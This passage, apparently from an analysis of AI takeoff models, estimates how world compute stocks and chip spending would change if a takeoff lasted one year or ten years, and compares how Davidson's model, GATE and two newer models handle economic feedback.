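| 3 | 2× | 1.6× |
| 4 | 2.6× | 2.1× |
| 5 | 3.6× | 2.9× |

If takeoff lasted one year, the world would end it with only 8% more compute than it would have had without a takeoff. A leading lab could gain much more by taking chips from others. Models of a takeoff this short can treat world compute as a fixed input with little error. GATE's immediate surge in spending is a poor approximation over such a short period.

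If takeoff lasted ten years, the fixed input would be badly wrong. Additions to the stock of compute in the fifth year are about 2.8 times those of the fourth. If they kept growing at that rate until the tenth year, the stock would be 15 times as large as on the old trend. With price-performance improving 1.4× a year, spending on chips would have to double every year, a 32-fold rise between the fifth year and the tenth. The world could afford that only if AI had already made the economy grow much faster. Davidson's model and GATE include this feedback, but the two newer models leave it out.
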